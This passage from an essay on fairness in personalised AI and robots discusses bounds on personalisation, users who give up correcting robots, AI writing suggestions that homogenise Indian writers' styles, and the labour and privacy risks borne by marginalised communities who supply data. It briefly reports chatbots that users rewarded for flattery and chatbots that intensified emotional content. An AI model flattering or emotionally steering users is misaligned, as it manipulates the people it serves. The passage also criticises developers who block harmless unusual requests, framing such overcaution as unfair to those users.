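The unusual preferences discussed so far have been harmless. John Harsanyi, an economist and utilitarian, argued in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) that antisocial preferences, such as sadism and envy, shouldn't count at all. If someone wants a robot to hide his wife's medication, no one should reduce the number of corrections he has to make before it complies.

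In *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), Hannah Kirk, who led the PRISM studies, and her co-authors warned that personalised language models could reinforce people's biases, reduce them to their identities and narrow the information they see. They therefore argued for a policy framework that permits personalisation only within certain bounds. PRISM-X later found that users rewarded flattery, which is another reason to limit how far chatbots satisfy some preferences that nearly everybody has.

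It is less clear how much of the risk comes from personalisation itself. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots had access to the earlier conversations, some had a summary of a survey the person had filled in, and some had no personal information. Most of the changes over the five days came from repeated use rather than personalisation, although personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information. After chatbots in a pilot intensified the emotional content of conversations, the researchers instructed the chatbots in all three groups to avoid this. Such limits seem sensible whether or not a chatbot is personalised.

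Limits become a fairness problem when developers mistake unusual requests for harmful ones. If a developer blocked a request because most annotators found it strange, the people whom the dataset already served badly would also lose the chance to teach the system. A limit should depend on who could get hurt. A maximum speed for a feeding robot's fork, for example, protects the person eating. Whitneck's wish for more than 100 seconds between bites put nobody in obvious danger, so a limit that ruled it out would need another justification. Where people reasonably disagree about a limit, Coyne's argument for binding input from a representative group applies, but that group should include people whom the refusal would affect.

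### People who stop correcting

Newman and colleagues point out that if a robot starts from a population's habits and doesn't adapt, a person must either accept what it does or keep correcting it. Adaptation solves this problem only for people who keep correcting the robot long enough for it to adapt.

If all five unusual users give up after three corrections and live with the robot's habits, ordinary pretraining appears to require only 205 corrections in total. The largest burden is three, the sum of squares is 425, and nobody comes near the ceiling of eight. Ordinary pretraining now scores better than the extra data under every rule, because the people it serves worst have stopped correcting the robot. A developer could detect this by occasionally asking users to arrange a shelf themselves and comparing the result with what they had been accepting from the robot.

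Newman, Biswas and colleagues (2020) tested for this kind of influence directly in *Examining the Effects of Anticipatory Robot Assistance on Human Decision Making*. They analysed the choices of 99 people who picked one of three unfamiliar sweets for a robot arm to hand them. The software predicted each person's favourite from their eye movements. The arm then moved towards the predicted favourite for a third of the participants, moved towards the predicted least favourite for another third, and stayed still for the rest. Neither of the groups that saw the arm move chose the suggested sweet significantly more often than the predictions from the still-arm group would suggest.

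This is weak evidence that people stick to their original choice. In a preliminary round, the software picked the right sweet only 44 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, so the researchers often didn't know what a person had wanted before the robot moved. Disagreeing with the arm also took only the press of a different button. Even so, one participant reported choosing a different sweet because the robot seemed to want them to take the middle one. Another considered changing but kept the same choice to make the robot's job easier.

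The evidence is stronger for writing. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. Some wrote unaided, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4o whenever they paused. The suggestions made both groups more productive, but the Americans gained more. They also made the Indians' writing more like the Americans', to the point that some Indians described their own food and festivals as an outsider might.

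The Indian participants thus got less help and gave up more of their own style, a combination that a count of corrections would miss. GPT-4o's suggestions reflect its general training text as well as any preference data, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from annotators. Some writers may also have accepted suggestions because they liked the new phrasing better.

That is easier to believe of someone who knew how to refuse. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) warns that sophisticated personalisation may mainly benefit people who are comfortable with technology. Two people with the same unusual habit could then end up with robots that behave very differently. If the company also treats every placement that nobody undoes as approval, its next dataset will record the person who gave in as satisfied with plates stacked by size.

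### Who supplies the missing data

When AI systems need extra data from unusual users, those users have to provide it. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025), a paper on a dataset of dishes from around the world, stresses that taking part in data collection is work and can be a bad experience. It cites research on the "epistemic burden" that communities take on when they produce data about their own lives.

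*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) shows how much work this can involve. The researchers worked with three organisations, representing people with visual impairments in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya and little people in the United States. They wanted a model for each community that would score how well an AI-generated picture portrayed its members. Each organisation first assembled 400 photographs, with written descriptions and labels for the important details. At five minutes per photograph, that alone would take about 33 hours. The researchers then asked one leader from each community to rate 300 generated pictures.

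The scorers agreed with the communities' ratings significantly better than standard measures did. But their accuracy kept improving until around 300 ratings, and the scorer for a community that supplied fewer was unreliable. A small organisation with little time could therefore do a lot of work and still end up with a poor model.

Having one person do the rating spared everyone else the work, but it gave that person's mistakes great influence. The researchers justify the choice with Coyne's idea of authority. Coyne says that a lone annotator has no authority just from being an annotator, and relies mainly on random or representative selection to provide it. Here the authority came from the organisations, whose leaders had spent time building agreement among members before they rated anything. That is a reasonable alternative for a community with an organisation that its members trust, but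 grey sheep have no such organisation.

The researchers protected the leaders by removing pictures with deformed bodies beforehand, but as a result the scorers may not recognise such pictures reliably. A model can learn to reject the worst outputs only if someone looks at them, and the people best able to judge them may also be the most upset by them.

The best argument for still asking marginalised groups for data is that one person's contribution can save many others from explaining the same thing. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) calls it unfair to leave the work of educating others entirely to marginalised groups, but adds that pooled data can spare individuals from doing it one conversation at a time. Suppose 20 people who keep kosher supply 300 ratings each, that a rating takes as much effort as a correction, and that the data later saves every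 similar user eight corrections. The group then saves effort overall once the data has helped more than 750 users. Even then, the 20 contributors do far more work than the data saves them, so the developer should pay them. A group with fewer than 750 potential users would do better with a method that needs less data.

Contributors face risks as well as extra work. According to *Terms of Care* (2026), a study of how disability communities might govern their own data, collecting more of this data can increase surveillance, violate privacy and reinforce narrow definitions of disability. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar danger for queer people, because some developers have tried to build technology that claims to identify them. Recordings labelled with the speakers' sexuality could help someone build such a system, even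 if they were collected so that voice assistants would understand those speakers better.

Refusing to disclose anything can also do harm. *Minoritised Ethnic People's Security and Privacy Concerns and Responses* (2025) describes the difficulties many people have when online services ask about their ethnicity. It also points out that services need this information to detect discrimination, which patchy records make harder. The people with the most reason to withhold the data may therefore be the ones harmed when it is missing.

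A developer can reduce the risk by asking for less information. A robot company learning where dairy plates go needs to know that some households keep two sets of dishes, but it doesn't need their names or religion. Communities can also set their own conditions. *Terms of Care* offers a template for licensing their data, intended to allow beneficial uses while guarding against misuse. A licence gives them grounds to object when a company breaks its terms, but they first have to find out about the breach, which adds to their burden.
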